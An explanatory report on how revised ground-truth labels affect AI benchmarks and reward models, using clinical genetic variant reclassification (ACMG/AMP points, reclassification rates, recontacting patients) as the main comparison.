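# Handling AI training labels, evaluations and past oversight decisions when the ground truth is revised

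## What it means to revise a ground-truth label

A ground-truth label is the answer that people treat as correct when they train or test an AI model, such as the diagnosis attached to a scan, the solution to a maths problem, or the verdict that one chatbot reply is better than another. People choose each label based on what they know at the time, and any later change to it is a revision. Clinical genetics has dealt with revisions for decades, because laboratories keep changing their interpretations of particular differences in people's DNA, often after the patient has received the first result.

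Jeanne Evert, the sister of the tennis champion Chris Evert, died of ovarian cancer in 2020. Genetic testing had found a variant (a difference from the reference DNA sequence) in BRCA1, a gene in which some variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The laboratory classified it as a variant of uncertain significance. Many such variants turn out to be harmless and some cause cancer, as the genetic counsellor Ellen Matloff explained in a post on the case. At first nobody recommended testing Jeanne's siblings. In late 2021, Chris Evert learned by phone that the variant was now "very clearly pathogenic", meaning disease-causing, according to her own account in Today. She took the test, carried the same variant, and had surgery that revealed a stage 1 cancer. A laboratory had kept Jeanne's blood in case new data came in, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Tennis Champion Chris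 Evert Raises Awareness For Ovarian Cancer*. Chris Evert's cancer has since returned, as CBS News' *Chris Evert announces her ovarian cancer has returned* (2026) reported. The label on Jeanne's variant changed after her death, although her DNA had stayed the same.

The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished and very hard mathematics problems. It had already scored models on the benchmark when it started rechecking the problems. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 corrected problems and 12 withdrawn ones. Whether a correction changes the question, the answer or both, a model's score on the faulty version is no longer a reliable guide to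 whether it can do the problem.

Both episodes leave open how often labels change and in which direction, who needs to be told, and what should happen to the models, scores and decisions already based on the old label.

### How a laboratory classifies a variant

Each human genome differs from the reference sequence in about 5 million places, and a laboratory has to work out which of those differences, if any, explains a patient's illness. The international standard for this is the ACMG/AMP scheme, which the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology published in 2015. British laboratories apply it using *ACGS Best Practice Guidelines for Variant Classification in Rare Disease 2024* (Durkie, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024).

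The scientist checks whether the variant is absent from databases of the general population, as the cause of a severe rare disease should be. They also consider how severely it disrupts the protein and whether laboratory experiments or computer predictions suggest damage. Within the family, they check whether the variant is inherited along with the illness or appeared for the first time in an affected child whose parents lack it. They also consider whether the patient's symptoms fit this gene and few others.

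The 2015 scheme combined the answers using rules written in words. Durkie and colleagues recommend a later version that uses points: 8 for very strong evidence that the variant causes disease, 4 for strong, 2 for moderate and 1 for supporting. Evidence that the variant is harmless subtracts 4, 2 or 1, and the total determines the class.

| Class | Points | Implied probability that the variant causes disease |
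|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 10 or more | above 99% |
| Likely pathogenic | 6 to 9 | 90% to 99% |
| Uncertain significance (VUS) | 0 to 5 | 10% to 81% |
| Likely benign | −1 to −5 | 5% down to 0.3% |
| Benign | −6 or lower | about 0.1% or less |

According to *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020), points are proportional to the logarithm of the odds, so adding points multiplies the odds. Laner (2026), in a talk on the scheme, gave the multipliers: 2.08 for a supporting item, 4.33 for a moderate one, 18.7 for a strong one and 350 for a very strong one. If the variant has a 10% chance of being pathogenic to begin with, the odds are 1 to 9. Six points multiply those odds by about 81 and raise them to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, which is the confidence that "likely" expresses. A laboratory that calls a hundred variants "likely pathogenic"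 on exactly six points should expect about ten of those calls to be wrong, even if it does everything right.

The uncertain class runs from a 10% chance of disease to about 81%. *Stepwise ABC system for classification of any type of genetic variant* places in it variants about which too little is known, variants with conflicting evidence, and variants that fall just short of 90%, which some geneticists call "hot". A variant with a single piece of evidence also stays in the class, even if that piece is very strong and worth 8 points, because Durkie and colleagues require a second item before a variant can leave (except for one type of benign evidence that stands alone). The edges of the class matter because, under the 2015 guidelines, clinicians should not base decisions on a VUS, whereas a pathogenic result can change the care of the patient and of every relative who then tests positive.

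The boundaries are conventions. Laner's slides start the benign class at −4, where the same arithmetic gives a probability just under 1%, so a variant with −5 points is benign on the slides but only likely benign in a British laboratory. Experts also sometimes disagree when they work from identical evidence. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues tested a draft of the next standards on 30 variants, each classified about 26 times. On a coarse scale of three classes, agreement exceeded 90% for 28 of the 30 variants, but one deletion received 16 votes for likely pathogenic and 10 for uncertain. For two variants that the rules classed as "likely benign" by a single point, 42% of curators disagreed with that result.

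### Where labels enter AI

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an answer key made up of ground-truth labels. A model's score is usually the share of its answers that match the key. If a label is wrong, a model gets credit for repeating the error and none for answering correctly.

Labels also shape models during training. A reward model learns from human or AI judgments, typically of the form "this reply is better than that one", and then scores another model's outputs while that model trains. The judgments are the labels, so a bad batch of them teaches the reward model to favor worse replies, and the second model learns to produce those replies. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an answer key or an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a computer program. The model earns reward if its answer matches the key or passes the check. If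 the key is wrong, the model is rewarded every time it gives the matching wrong answer.

Developers rarely revisit any of this. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) note that benchmark labels are frozen at release and that later benchmarks copy them, including the errors. They found mistakes from GSM8K, an older set of maths problems, in newer benchmarks. They also suggest that items with no clear best answer may still be usable in training, where noise averages out over many examples, but make poor test items because models are ranked as if every label were correct.

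That argument works for random label error but not for systematic error, where the wrong labels all err in the same direction. If the people comparing replies tend to pick the longer one regardless of content, more of their judgments will only train the reward model more thoroughly to score longer replies higher.

### Four reasons a label changes

Sometimes new evidence about the item comes in. *Cosegregation analysis following an excellent response to olaparib* describes a patient with metastatic pancreatic cancer and a rare variant in BRCA2, a gene similar to BRCA1 in its effects. Under the rules, the variant was a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), but researchers then followed it through 71 members of one large Slovenian family and reclassified it as pathogenic. (Before the reclassification, a specially convened board of experts had proposed a type of drug used for carriers of harmful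 BRCA variants, and the patient had a complete response lasting 48 months.) An AI equivalent would be a training photograph of a mole that a dermatologist labelled benign and a biopsy later showed to be melanoma.

Sometimes a label is revised because the criteria for judging the evidence change, while the evidence stays the same. *Reassessment of variants of uncertain significance in tumor suppressor genes* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes a 58-year-old man with benign skin tumours who had lost a kidney to cancer, and whose half-brother had the same combination of illnesses. Both carried a variant in a gene called FH. Under the old criteria it scored 4 points, one each for its rarity, a computer prediction, its pattern in the family and the fit of the symptoms. New guidance made the symptoms alone worth 5, because testing finds an FH variant in about 90% of people with that clinical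 picture. It also removed the family point, which adds nothing when only one gene can explain the disease. The new total of 7 moved the variant from uncertain to likely pathogenic, though nobody had learned anything new about the man or his DNA. In AI, the same thing happens when a company rewrites its definition of harassment and the correct label changes for thousands of old posts in a training set.

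Changes in evidence and changes in criteria are hard to separate in practice. Kim and colleagues tried to do so with 122 variants that their hospital had classified as uncertain. They reclassified 21 using up-to-date databases and the old criteria, then 31 of the remaining 101 using the new criteria. But the first step also used the points system, which can change a variant's class by itself. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* compared points with the original classifications for 6,606 variants and got a different class for 299. More changes of this sort are coming, as the draft standards that Biesecker and colleagues tested divide the uncertain class into high, middle and low.

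Some revisions correct plain mistakes. A laboratory might count one observation under two headings, a kind of double-counting that Durkie and colleagues warn about. Without the surplus 2 points, a variant with 7 points drops back to uncertain. Land and Bikel give an AI example, a question about business etiquette in Japan. The reply marked as better claims that women "are expected to take the lead in business meetings", while the other discusses hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality.

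Some cases are less clear. In many of the items that Land and Bikel flagged, the winning reply follows the benchmark's construction rule to the letter, but the losing reply better fulfils the user's request. They count these as labelling errors. A benchmark's makers could answer that the rule *was* the criterion, and that a different key would make it a different test. Whether such a revision corrects a mistake or adopts a new standard depends on what the makers said the benchmark would measure.

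Finally, the world that the label describes can change. The correct answer to a test question about who governs a country can change at the next election, even if the original label was right. This problem rarely arises in genetics, because a variant's effect on a protein stays the same. *How does re-classification of variants of unknown significance (VUS) impact the management*, a study of breast and ovarian cancer patients, contains the nearest case. Five variants, carried by 46 of the patients, went from "likely benign" back to uncertain because people who had served as healthy comparisons later developed cancer. Strictly speaking, this is a case of new evidence, since those people's health changed but the variants did not.

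The distinction matters partly for fairness. A mistake was wrong when it was made, and better work would have avoided it, whereas a label later revised because of new evidence may have been the most reasonable one available. Chris Evert credited "the power of scientific progress" for the call about Jeanne's variant. If the laboratory had instead misread its own file, the family would have had a grievance.

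The cause of a revision also helps people decide which other labels to check. New evidence about one variant or one photograph usually concerns only that item and its copies. If the label was a mistake, the faulty rule or careless source behind it probably produced others. New criteria put every item judged under the old ones in doubt, including those that nobody has complained about. When the world has changed, the old score may still be a fair record of what a model knew at the time, provided the date was recorded.

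### Where genetics and AI differ

A variant report concerns one identifiable patient, who has a doctor, a file and relatives with some of the same DNA, so it is possible to search for the people affected when a variant is reclassified. *Recontacting in clinical practice* describes one such search. When the BRCA1 variant c.594-2A>C was no longer classed as pathogenic, the British professional association issued an alert to find the people and families who had tested positive for it.

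Geneticists use the term "recontact" for telling a person already tested, or their clinician, that the result has changed. Even when the patient's name is known, it may be unclear who should do this. *Recontacting patients in clinical genetics services* describes a child with developmental delay, referred in 2004, whose pregnant older sister was worried about her own baby. The laboratory found a variant of uncertain significance, which a decade later is classified as pathogenic. Should the laboratory tell the geneticist, write to the family, or send a new report to the child's regular doctor?

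AI has no equivalent of the patient file, because a training label is pooled with thousands or millions of others and its effect on any particular output is usually impossible to trace. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with 78% of the benchmark labels their method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. The model had been trained on 40 million pairs of replies from public datasets. It may have learned the errors there by accident, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, and its answers alone are not enough to tell which. It is just as hard to find the users affected by a revision. Epoch AI published a changelog and kept the first version of FrontierMath available, which is good practice, but anyone who chose a model because of its old score has to find the correction themselves.

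Genetics also has an official way to report that the answer is unknown, which a typical answer key lacks. Land and Bikel found items that had duplicate options or whose answers depended on a convention, yet each had one answer marked as correct. AI datasets therefore record as definite some labels that a laboratory would report as uncertain, and a later change to one of them looks like the correction of an error.

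Revised labels are in one respect easier to deal with in AI than in medicine. A developer who still has a model's answers can easily grade them again against a corrected key, and one who has lost them can often run the model again. Retraining takes more work but is possible. A surgeon, however, cannot restore ovaries that a patient had removed because of a label the laboratory later withdrew. Nor can a developer undo what people have already done on the advice of a badly trained model.

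## How often genetic variants are reclassified

In two cohorts of more than a million people each, laboratories reclassified between 7% and 8% of the variants they had once called uncertain. At least four in five of those variants became benign or likely benign. Labels that were definite from the start rarely switched between benign and pathogenic. The 7% figure depends heavily on how often a laboratory reviews its old labels, and it is well below the chance that a patient's uncertain result will change.

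### The large cohorts

In *Prevalence of variant reclassification following hereditary cancer genetic testing*, Mersch, Brown and colleagues reviewed the records of one commercial laboratory that had tested 1.45 million people for inherited cancer risk from 2006 onwards. The laboratory issued 1.67 million first reports, and later issued 59,955 amended ones because a variant had changed class. It reclassified 2,868 of the 44,777 different variants it had seen, or 6.4%.

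Almost all the changes that mattered to patients were reclassifications of variants of uncertain significance (VUS). The laboratory reclassified 2,048 of its 26,670 VUS (7.7%). Of these, 91.2% became benign or likely benign and 8.7% became pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Only 61 of 9,112 pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants (0.7%) moved to a different clinical category, as did 15 of 8,995 benign or likely benign variants (0.2%). The remaining 744 changes must have been moves within a category, such as from likely pathogenic to pathogenic, which usually don't change a patient's care.

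*Rates and Classification of Variants of Uncertain Significance* (Chen, Facio and colleagues, 2023) covers another company, Invitae, and a wider range of disorders, including heart, nerve and eye diseases as well as cancer. Invitae tested about 1.69 million people between 2014 and 2022, and 41% of them still had at least one VUS at the end. The company had called 512,983 different variants uncertain at some point, and it resolved 37,699 (7.3%) of them. It reclassified about 80% of those as benign or likely benign and 20% as pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

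At Invitae, upgrades came faster than downgrades, taking a mean of 22.4 months compared with 30.7. In the cohort that Mersch and colleagues studied, downgrades came faster, with a median of 1.17 years compared with 1.86 for upgrades. These figures cover only variants that had already resolved when each study closed, so they don't measure how long an uncertain variant takes to resolve. A change that took ten years could not appear in Invitae's eight years of data. *The effects of genomic germline variant reclassification on clinical cancer care* reports on 1,743 people in Southern California, some of whom were first tested in 1996. The median time to a change in this group was 3.55 years, and the longest was 20.2 years. Of the 315 variants that changed, 51 did so more than once.

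Other cohorts include variants of every class. Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS*, pooled 151,368 variants from four American laboratories and compared each variant's earliest class in the study period with its current one. The two classes matched for 96.7% of variants. Those that changed were 4.3 times as likely to move toward benign as toward pathogenic. In Ontario, Hahn, Mighton and colleagues, in *Variant classification changes over time in the clinical molecular diagnostic laboratory setting*, followed 8,075 variants from patients tested for hereditary cancer or polycystic kidney disease between 2012 and 2022. The laboratory changed the class of 578 (7.2%). In 351 cases the variant crossed a clinically important boundary. Only 336 ended in a different clinical category from the one they started in,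 so about 15 must have crossed and returned.

A Spanish hospital found a far higher rate, with 36.2% of variants changing class. In *The importance of variant reinterpretation in inherited cardiovascular diseases*, Fernandez-Falgueras, Coll and colleagues (2024) re-evaluated 1,425 variants that their unit in Girona had reported between 2012 and 2021. They left out variants the unit had called benign or likely benign.

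### Most labels get only one look

Much of the gap between 7% and 36% probably comes from differences in who reviewed which variants, though heart genes may also be harder to interpret than cancer genes. Harrison and Rehm (2019) write in *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?* that most laboratories re-examine a variant when it turns up in another patient, when a clinician asks, or when new guidelines come out. A variant that meets none of those conditions keeps its class regardless of what has since been published about it.

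Hahn and colleagues report how many variants the Ontario laboratory looked at again, and it was 1,912 of the 8,075, or 23.7%. The published rate is therefore the product of two numbers:

share re-evaluated × share of those that changed = 23.7% × 30.2% = 7.2%

Only the 30.2% has much to do with genetics. The 23.7% reflects the laboratory's policy and staffing, and which patients it happened to test. If the laboratory had re-evaluated twice as many variants, its published rate might have nearly doubled without any new discovery.

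The laboratories in Bennett and colleagues' study show the same gap. Two of them, Labcorp and Quest, recorded every evaluation, and both had evaluated the vast majority of their variants only once.

| Cohort | Changed, of all variants | Changed, of those re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario (Hahn and colleagues) | 7.2% | 30% |
| Four US laboratories (Bennett and colleagues) | 3.3% | 12% at Labcorp, 25% at Quest |
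| Girona (Fernandez-Falgueras and colleagues) | 36% | 36% (the team re-evaluated all of them) |

The variants that Ontario re-evaluated were probably more likely to change than the rest, because new evidence, such as a second patient, often prompts a review. Applying the 30% figure to the variants that nobody re-evaluated would therefore be a mistake. The true share of outdated labels in the Ontario files is above 7%, but nobody knows how far above.

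The Girona study avoids this selection, but many of its labels were old. More than 40% of the labels from each year up to 2017 changed, against 35% of those from 2018 and under 5% of those from 2021. Fernandez-Falgueras and colleagues conclude that labels should be reviewed about every two years. The higher rates for older labels reflect both the longer time for evidence to build up and the greater chance that a label predates the 2015 ACMG/AMP rules and gnomAD, a public database that shows how common each variant is in the general population. All 198 variants that ended up as benign did so because the databases showed they were too common to cause a rare disease, and that kind of correction happens only once. They expect lower rates for recent labels as long as nothing comparable arrives, so the 40% should not serve as a forecast of how many of today's labels will have changed in five years.

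Several smaller studies support the idea that policy drives the rate. *Comparison of The Results of Sponsored Genetic Testing Panels* looked at patients with inherited retinal disease whose samples had gone to one of two companies. Invitae issued 59 amended reports, or 0.54 per patient, and the other company issued 3, or 0.03 per patient. The patients and gene panels were different, but biology is unlikely to explain an eighteenfold gap. Most of Invitae's amendments made little practical difference, as 52 of the 59 left the overall result unchanged. In *A multicenter study of clinical impact of variant of uncertain significance reclassification*, the share of people with a VUS who had one reclassified ranged from 4.8% to 20.2% across four American cancer care settings.

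*Improvement of variant reclassification in genetic neurodevelopmental conditions* compares Simons Searchlight, a research programme that actively follows its participants, with ClinVar, the US public archive where laboratories post their variant classifications. For three of the four genes compared, Searchlight had reclassified a significantly larger share of its uncertain variants.

Whether upgrades or downgrades are more common can depend on which variants are re-evaluated. In the big cohorts, downgrades outnumber upgrades by at least four to one. *Impact of Variant Reclassification* covers 258 uncertain variants that clinicians or colleagues asked the Greenwood Genetic Center to re-evaluate between 2019 and 2024. The centre upgraded 45 and downgraded 27, presumably because people ask about variants they already suspect of causing disease.

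### Variants, reports and patients

Mersch and colleagues give two reclassification rates for the same laboratory over the same years. The laboratory reclassified 7.7% of its distinct uncertain variants, but 24.9% (46,890 out of 184,327) when each variant is counted once for every report it appeared in. The second rate is higher because the variants that changed class had appeared in about 23 reports each, compared with five or six for the others.

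That difference makes sense because evidence accumulates faster for frequently seen variants, and they come up for review more often. They are also more likely to be harmless, because severe rare diseases are not caused by common variants.

Counting patients instead of variants gives similar results. At Invitae, the 37,699 resolved variants affected 163,977 people. Chen and colleagues' figures imply that this was between 19% and 24% of everyone who had ever received an uncertain result, depending on how many of the 163,977 also had another VUS that stayed uncertain. People with uncertain results at the end of the study had two each on average, so many had more than one chance of a change. In *How does re-classification of variants of unknown significance (VUS) impact the management*, the study of breast and ovarian cancer patients, 26 of 236 variants (11%) changed class, and 146 of the 459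 patients (32%) had one of them.

Upgrades made up 20% of the resolved variants at Invitae but affected only about 10% of the patients with a resolved variant, because a typical upgraded variant was found in two or three patients and a typical downgraded one in five. Uncertain variants were reclassified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic for 17,206 people, about 1% of everyone the company tested.

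So a laboratory planning its workload needs the rate per variant, but the rate per report or per patient is more useful to a patient who wants to know whether their result will change. That rate is still an average, and common variants raise it, so someone whose variant has never been found in anyone else should expect a chance below 24.9%.

### Which uncertain variants move

For years, Bennett and colleagues' four laboratories have divided variants of uncertain significance (VUS) into three subclasses for internal use. VUS-high means the evidence leans toward pathogenic, VUS-low means it leans toward benign, and VUS-mid means it is balanced or missing.

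Among reclassified variants in the VUS-low subclass, nine moved toward benign for every one that moved toward pathogenic. The ratio was six to one for VUS-mid and only 1.4 to one for VUS-high, the subclass most likely to be reclassified (10.2%). No VUS-low variant was reclassified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic during the study.

The ratio of 1.4 downgrades to one upgrade understates how alarming a VUS-high result can be, because it counts a move from VUS-high to VUS-mid as a downgrade even though the variant is still uncertain. The paper reports that 519 VUS-high variants moved, which works out to roughly 215 upgrades and 300 downgrades. All the upgraded variants became likely pathogenic or pathogenic, since VUS-high is the top of the uncertain class. Only two of the downgraded variants became likely benign, and none became benign. Nearly every VUS-high variant that left the uncertain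 class was therefore reclassified as likely pathogenic or pathogenic. Still, the upgrades were only about 4% of all VUS-high variants, and roughly nine in ten stayed VUS-high.

*The ten year evolution of Sherloc* found the same pattern on a finer scale. Sherloc is the points system that Invitae uses to classify variants. A variant's net score (points for pathogenic minus points for benign) predicted the ratio of upgrades to downgrades, accounting for 95% of the variation in its logarithm (r² = 0.95). The score was much worse at predicting whether a variant would be reclassified at all (r² = 0.49). This makes sense if the direction of a reclassification depends on the existing evidence, while the chance of one also depends on whether anyone produces more evidence.

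Bennett and colleagues suggest that laboratories could play down VUS-low results or leave them out of reports. One of the four laboratories, Baylor Genetics, already omits them from its hereditary cancer reports unless a clinician asks. The zero upgrades are encouraging, but most variants in the files had only one evaluation, and an upgrade needs at least two. There were also a few unusual cases, including a VUS-low variant that the laboratory had assessed as a possible cause of a rare single-gene form of diabetes and that was later classified as a likely risk factor for type 2 diabetes.

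### New evidence or new criteria

*The ten year evolution of Sherloc* gives the best available estimate of how many reclassifications come from new evidence and how many from new criteria. Invitae has classified variants with 19 versions of Sherloc since 2016. The study tracked 32,241 variants that the company had classified under the oldest version. By 2025 the company had reclassified 3,834 of the uncertain ones, and 2,801 of those changes, or 73%, relied on criteria that did not exist in that version.

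*Ten Years of Experience with an Iterative, Points-based Variant Classification Framework*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same system, breaks down about 65,000 changes to uncertain variants between 2015 and 2023. The number of criteria grew from 134 to 300 over the versions the abstract reviewed. Machine-learning criteria led to 55% of the changes and gnomAD criteria to 14%. Only 24% came from new data that the original criteria could handle, such as a report of another patient.

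The 73% reflects new evidence as well as new rules. The gnomAD criteria were introduced to bring in a new body of evidence, and would have been useless without the database. The machine-learning criteria come closer to a pure change of rules. Yuya Kobayashi, a scientist at Invitae, said in an interview for The Scientist's *Genetic Variant Classification* that the biggest cause of change was the use of machine learning to reanalyse *existing* data. The ten-year study also found that removing the AI-related criteria from recent classifications changed about a fifth of them.

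This is compatible with the conclusion of Chen and colleagues, who studied the same company, that clinical evidence contributed most to reclassification. They measured how much more often each type of evidence appeared in reclassified variants than in other variants. Clinical evidence was 55 times as frequent in upgraded variants. One kind, the discovery that an affected child has a variant which neither parent carries, was more than 1,000 times as frequent. Such evidence is decisive but scarce. Machine learning contributes less to the classification of any single variant, but a laboratory can apply it to hundreds of thousands of variants at once.

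The Sherloc study also claims that the system has become more accurate, citing a fall in reversals, which are changes from benign to pathogenic or vice versa. The reversal rate fell about fortyfold, from 13 in 2,909 classifications (0.45%) under the oldest version to 7 in 61,587 (0.011%) under the newest.

But labels from 2016 have had nine years to be reversed, while labels from the newest version have had very little time. If reversals happen at a steady rate and accuracy never improved, the newest labels would need to be a little under three months old on average (nine years divided by 40) for time alone to explain the whole 40-fold fall. With 19 versions in roughly ten years, a version lasts about six months, and labels made evenly over six months have an average age of three months. This is a rough calculation, and the newest version may have been in use for longer than average, but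 it shows that the raw percentages are about as consistent with no improvement in accuracy as with a large one.

The percentages might instead count the changes that Invitae made while each version was in force. In that case, they would be misleading because machine learning moved many variants out of the uncertain class, and each of those changes adds to the denominator and lowers the percentage without making any reversal less likely. A fair test would compare, for each version, the share of labels reversed within a set period of being issued, such as two years. Even the oldest version's rate of 0.45% is low, and it is based on 13 cases.

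### The next standard

The criteria are due to change again, for every laboratory at once, when a draft standard known as version 4 replaces the 2015 rules. The draft uses flow diagrams to guide users through the evidence and is meant to close loopholes such as double-counting. Laner says one of its goals is a mechanism for ongoing updates, which would make changes to the criteria routine.

The pilot that Biesecker and colleagues presented in March 2026 gives some idea of how consistently people can apply it. Agreement exceeded 90% for 28 of the 30 variants with three classes, but for only 21 with the usual five. When the uncertain class was split into high, mid and low, agreement fell below 80% for four variants, three of which were large deletions that preserve the reading frame for the rest of the protein.

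Biesecker and colleagues gave every curator the same evidence, so differences in access to data can't explain the disagreements. They also chose variants that would test the rules hard, and curators would probably agree more often on everyday variants. But if two competent people with the same evidence and rules sometimes choose different classes, then some of the reclassifications in all the rates above happened because a different person did the second evaluation. None of the large cohorts counts these separately.

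Version 4 is still not in force, as far as public documents show. The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), one of the bodies writing it, launched a pilot calculator in April 2025 and had changed the evidence codes by August, according to its *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2025). In June 2026 ClinGen still told users that the calculator was for piloting a draft and was "not intended for clinical use". In August 2026 its *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a data format for the new classifications, was still marked as a draft that "may change significantly".

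Reclassification rates will probably jump after the switch. Bennett and colleagues expect many variants that their laboratories now call VUS-low to become likely benign, and some VUS-mid variants to become VUS-low. Little of the jump would come from new knowledge about the variants, which matters when comparing rates from before and after the switch.

### Is "likely" really 90%?

Researchers can also use reclassification records to check whether the label "likely pathogenic" warrants the 90% confidence it implies. Harrison and Rehm did this with ClinVar. Between January 2016 and July 2019, laboratories submitted 36,808 classifications of "likely pathogenic". By the end of that period they had changed 796 of them: 625 to pathogenic, 165 to uncertain, 4 to likely benign and 2 to benign.

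The answer depends on how the 165 uncertain variants are counted, since they could still turn out to be pathogenic or benign. For their most pessimistic estimate, Harrison and Rehm assumed that these variants would be resolved like other uncertain variants, about three-quarters of which end up on the benign side. That would add 42 correct labels and 123 wrong ones.

| Changes counted | Calculation | Share of "likely pathogenic" labels borne out |
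|---|---|---|
| Only those to pathogenic or benign | 625 of 627 | 99.7% |
| Also those to likely benign | 625 of 631 | 99.1% |
| Also those to uncertain, split as above | 667 of 796 | 83.8% |

Harrison and Rehm call 83.8% a worst case, because a variant that was once likely pathogenic has more evidence of pathogenicity than an average VUS. The bigger limitation is that all three figures are based only on the 2% of labels that changed. The other 98% were still likely pathogenic when the study ended, and these data can't show how many of them are wrong. An upgrade to "pathogenic" is also weak confirmation that the earlier label was right, because it comes from the same laboratory, which may have added only one more piece of evidence to what it already had.

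Among the likely pathogenic variants that were reclassified, 88.7% of those predicted to knock out the gene were upgraded to pathogenic, compared with 71.1% of missense variants, which change a single amino acid in the protein.

The Girona data show that "likely pathogenic" labels from earlier years could be very unreliable. Of the 226 variants that the hospital had given this label, 26 were reclassified as pathogenic, 46 as benign or likely benign, and 105 as uncertain, while 49 kept their label. Counted in the same way as the 99.1% figure, the label was correct for only 26 of the 72 variants that became pathogenic, benign or likely benign, or 36%. All 46 labels that changed to benign or likely benign dated from before the 2015 rules. A laboratory that takes "likely" to mean 90% certainty therefore needs to know which rules were in force when the variant was classified.

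Kobayashi and colleagues later ran a much larger check, using Invitae's history of more than two million variants over eight years. They published it in *JAMA Network Open*, and Kobayashi described it in the interview for The Scientist. When Sherloc had classified a variant as likely pathogenic or likely benign, new data confirmed that classification 99.9% of the time. Only about 0.06% of all reclassifications reversed the original label.

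Kobayashi concludes from this that if labels meant to be 90% certain are right 99.9% of the time, laboratories are applying a stricter threshold than the stated one, and must be reporting many variants as uncertain that already pass 90%. That would be a real problem, since 32% of the people in Chen and colleagues' cohort received only uncertain results.

The argument is plausible, but 99.9% probably overstates how reliable the labels are. Like Harrison and Rehm's 99.7%, it is based on labels that later data settled. A wrong "likely pathogenic" label also tends to move back to uncertain first. In ClinVar, 165 labels did so and only 6 moved to the benign side, so counting only complete reversals misses most of the labels that laboratories have come to doubt. Kobayashi also works for the company whose system is being graded. The evidence supports the claim that definite labels under the current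 rules rarely turn out to be the opposite of the truth, but it is weaker on how many of them a sceptical second reader would keep.

### Differences by ancestry

People whose ancestors did not come from Europe receive uncertain results more often, partly because population databases and medical studies include fewer of them, so a laboratory is less likely to find out that a variant is common and harmless. After adjusting for the number of genes tested, Chen and colleagues found that Invitae reported one variant of uncertain significance (VUS) for about every 46 genes it sequenced in Pacific Islanders and about every 71 in Ashkenazi Jewish people.

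It is much less clear whether those uncertain results also change at a different rate. Pleasant, Boggan and colleagues (2025), in *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry*, followed 932 patients at risk of breast cancer in Michigan. Laboratories reclassified 19% of the uncertain variants in White patients, 23% in Black patients and 27% in Asian patients, but the differences were not statistically significant. Across the whole group, 92% of the changes were downgrades, which is reassuring for patients who wondered whether it was only in Europeans that most uncertain variants turn out harmless.

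However, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of no difference, because the figure for Asian patients is based on 15 changes among 56 variants. After adjustment, the odds of a change for Asian patients could have been anywhere from 12% lower than for White patients to more than three times as high.

Other cohorts did find differences, but the differences were not consistent. In the study of four cancer care settings, Black patients made up 13.6% of the sample but 19.0% of those with a reclassification, while Asian patients made up 6.3% of the sample but 3.5% of those with a reclassification. In Southern California, overall rates were highest among minorities, but the pattern for the two BRCA genes differed from that for other genes. The denominator problem also affects these studies. If hospitals that serve different communities use different laboratories, a difference in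 the laboratories' review policies will look like a difference in ancestry.

Even if reclassification rates per variant turned out to be equal across racial groups, some groups would still receive more revised reports per person, provided that somebody re-evaluates the variants, because their patients have more uncertain results. In Michigan, 14.6% of Black patients and 14.6% of Asian patients had more than one uncertain variant, compared with 8.4% of White patients.

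## Whether revised results reach the people tested

When a laboratory reclassifies a variant, it usually sends a notice or an amended report to the clinician who ordered the test. The clinician tells the patient, and the patient tells any relatives who may carry the same variant. Any of these steps can fail, but the best-documented failures are between the laboratory and the clinic. Once a specialist clinic knows about a change, the patient has a good chance of hearing about it, though many patients later forget.

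### From the laboratory to the clinic

Clinics rely on laboratories to tell them when a result is revised. *Characterization of variant reclassification and patient re-contact in a cancer genetics clinic* (2022) covers one American clinic from 1997 to 2020. Its patients' results changed 232 times, and laboratories rather than clinic staff prompted 230 of the changes.

Laboratories don't always tell clinicians when they reclassify a variant. In *Reinterpretation, reclassification, and its downstream effects*, Dutch laboratory geneticists said they always report back when a clinician has asked about a variant. If they reclassify one for another reason, such as finding it in a new patient, they consider whether the change could affect anyone's care before notifying the clinicians of earlier patients. They report changes into or out of the pathogenic classes but not changes between benign and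 likely benign, and practice varies for changes between uncertain and benign. The geneticists often felt that the clinician should decide which changes matter, but clinicians can't do this for changes they haven't been told about.

Fortuno, Cops and colleagues (2024), in *Unrecognised actionability for breast cancer risk variants identified in a national-level review*, put similar questions to Australian laboratories and to the familial cancer clinics that use them, and the laboratories' answers didn't match the clinics'.

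| | Laboratories that say they routinely notify clinics | Clinic representatives who say laboratories routinely notify them |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades | 6 of 6 | 4 of 9 |
| Downgrades | 5 of 6 | 3 of 9 |

Eight of the nine clinic representatives said their databases were out of date because they didn't know about reclassifications. The laboratories and the clinics may both be answering honestly, since a laboratory could be sending its notices to the doctor who ordered the test while someone else maintains the clinic's database. These surveys can't settle the matter, because they are small and only record what people believe about their own workplace.

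The answers also suggest that laboratories and clinics are waiting for each other. Laboratories said they most often reviewed an old uncertain variant because a clinic had asked about it. Only two of the six reviewed such variants regularly, and three saw no clinical need to do so unless a clinic got in touch. But only two of the nine clinic representatives said they learned of changes by regularly reviewing their own records.

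### What patient records show

*Imprecision medicine* (2025) covered 5,158 patients seen at two American medical centres between 2015 and 2024. It compared the classifications in their health records and test reports with those in ClinVar, the public archive. At least 1.6% of the classifications that clinicians were using were outdated. In 26 cases, the laboratory that ran the test had posted the new class in ClinVar but the patient was never told. "This is not a large number of individuals, but it should be zero," Andrew Stergachis, the study's corresponding author, said in the Brotman Baty Institute's announcement of the results, also titled *Imprecision Medicine*.

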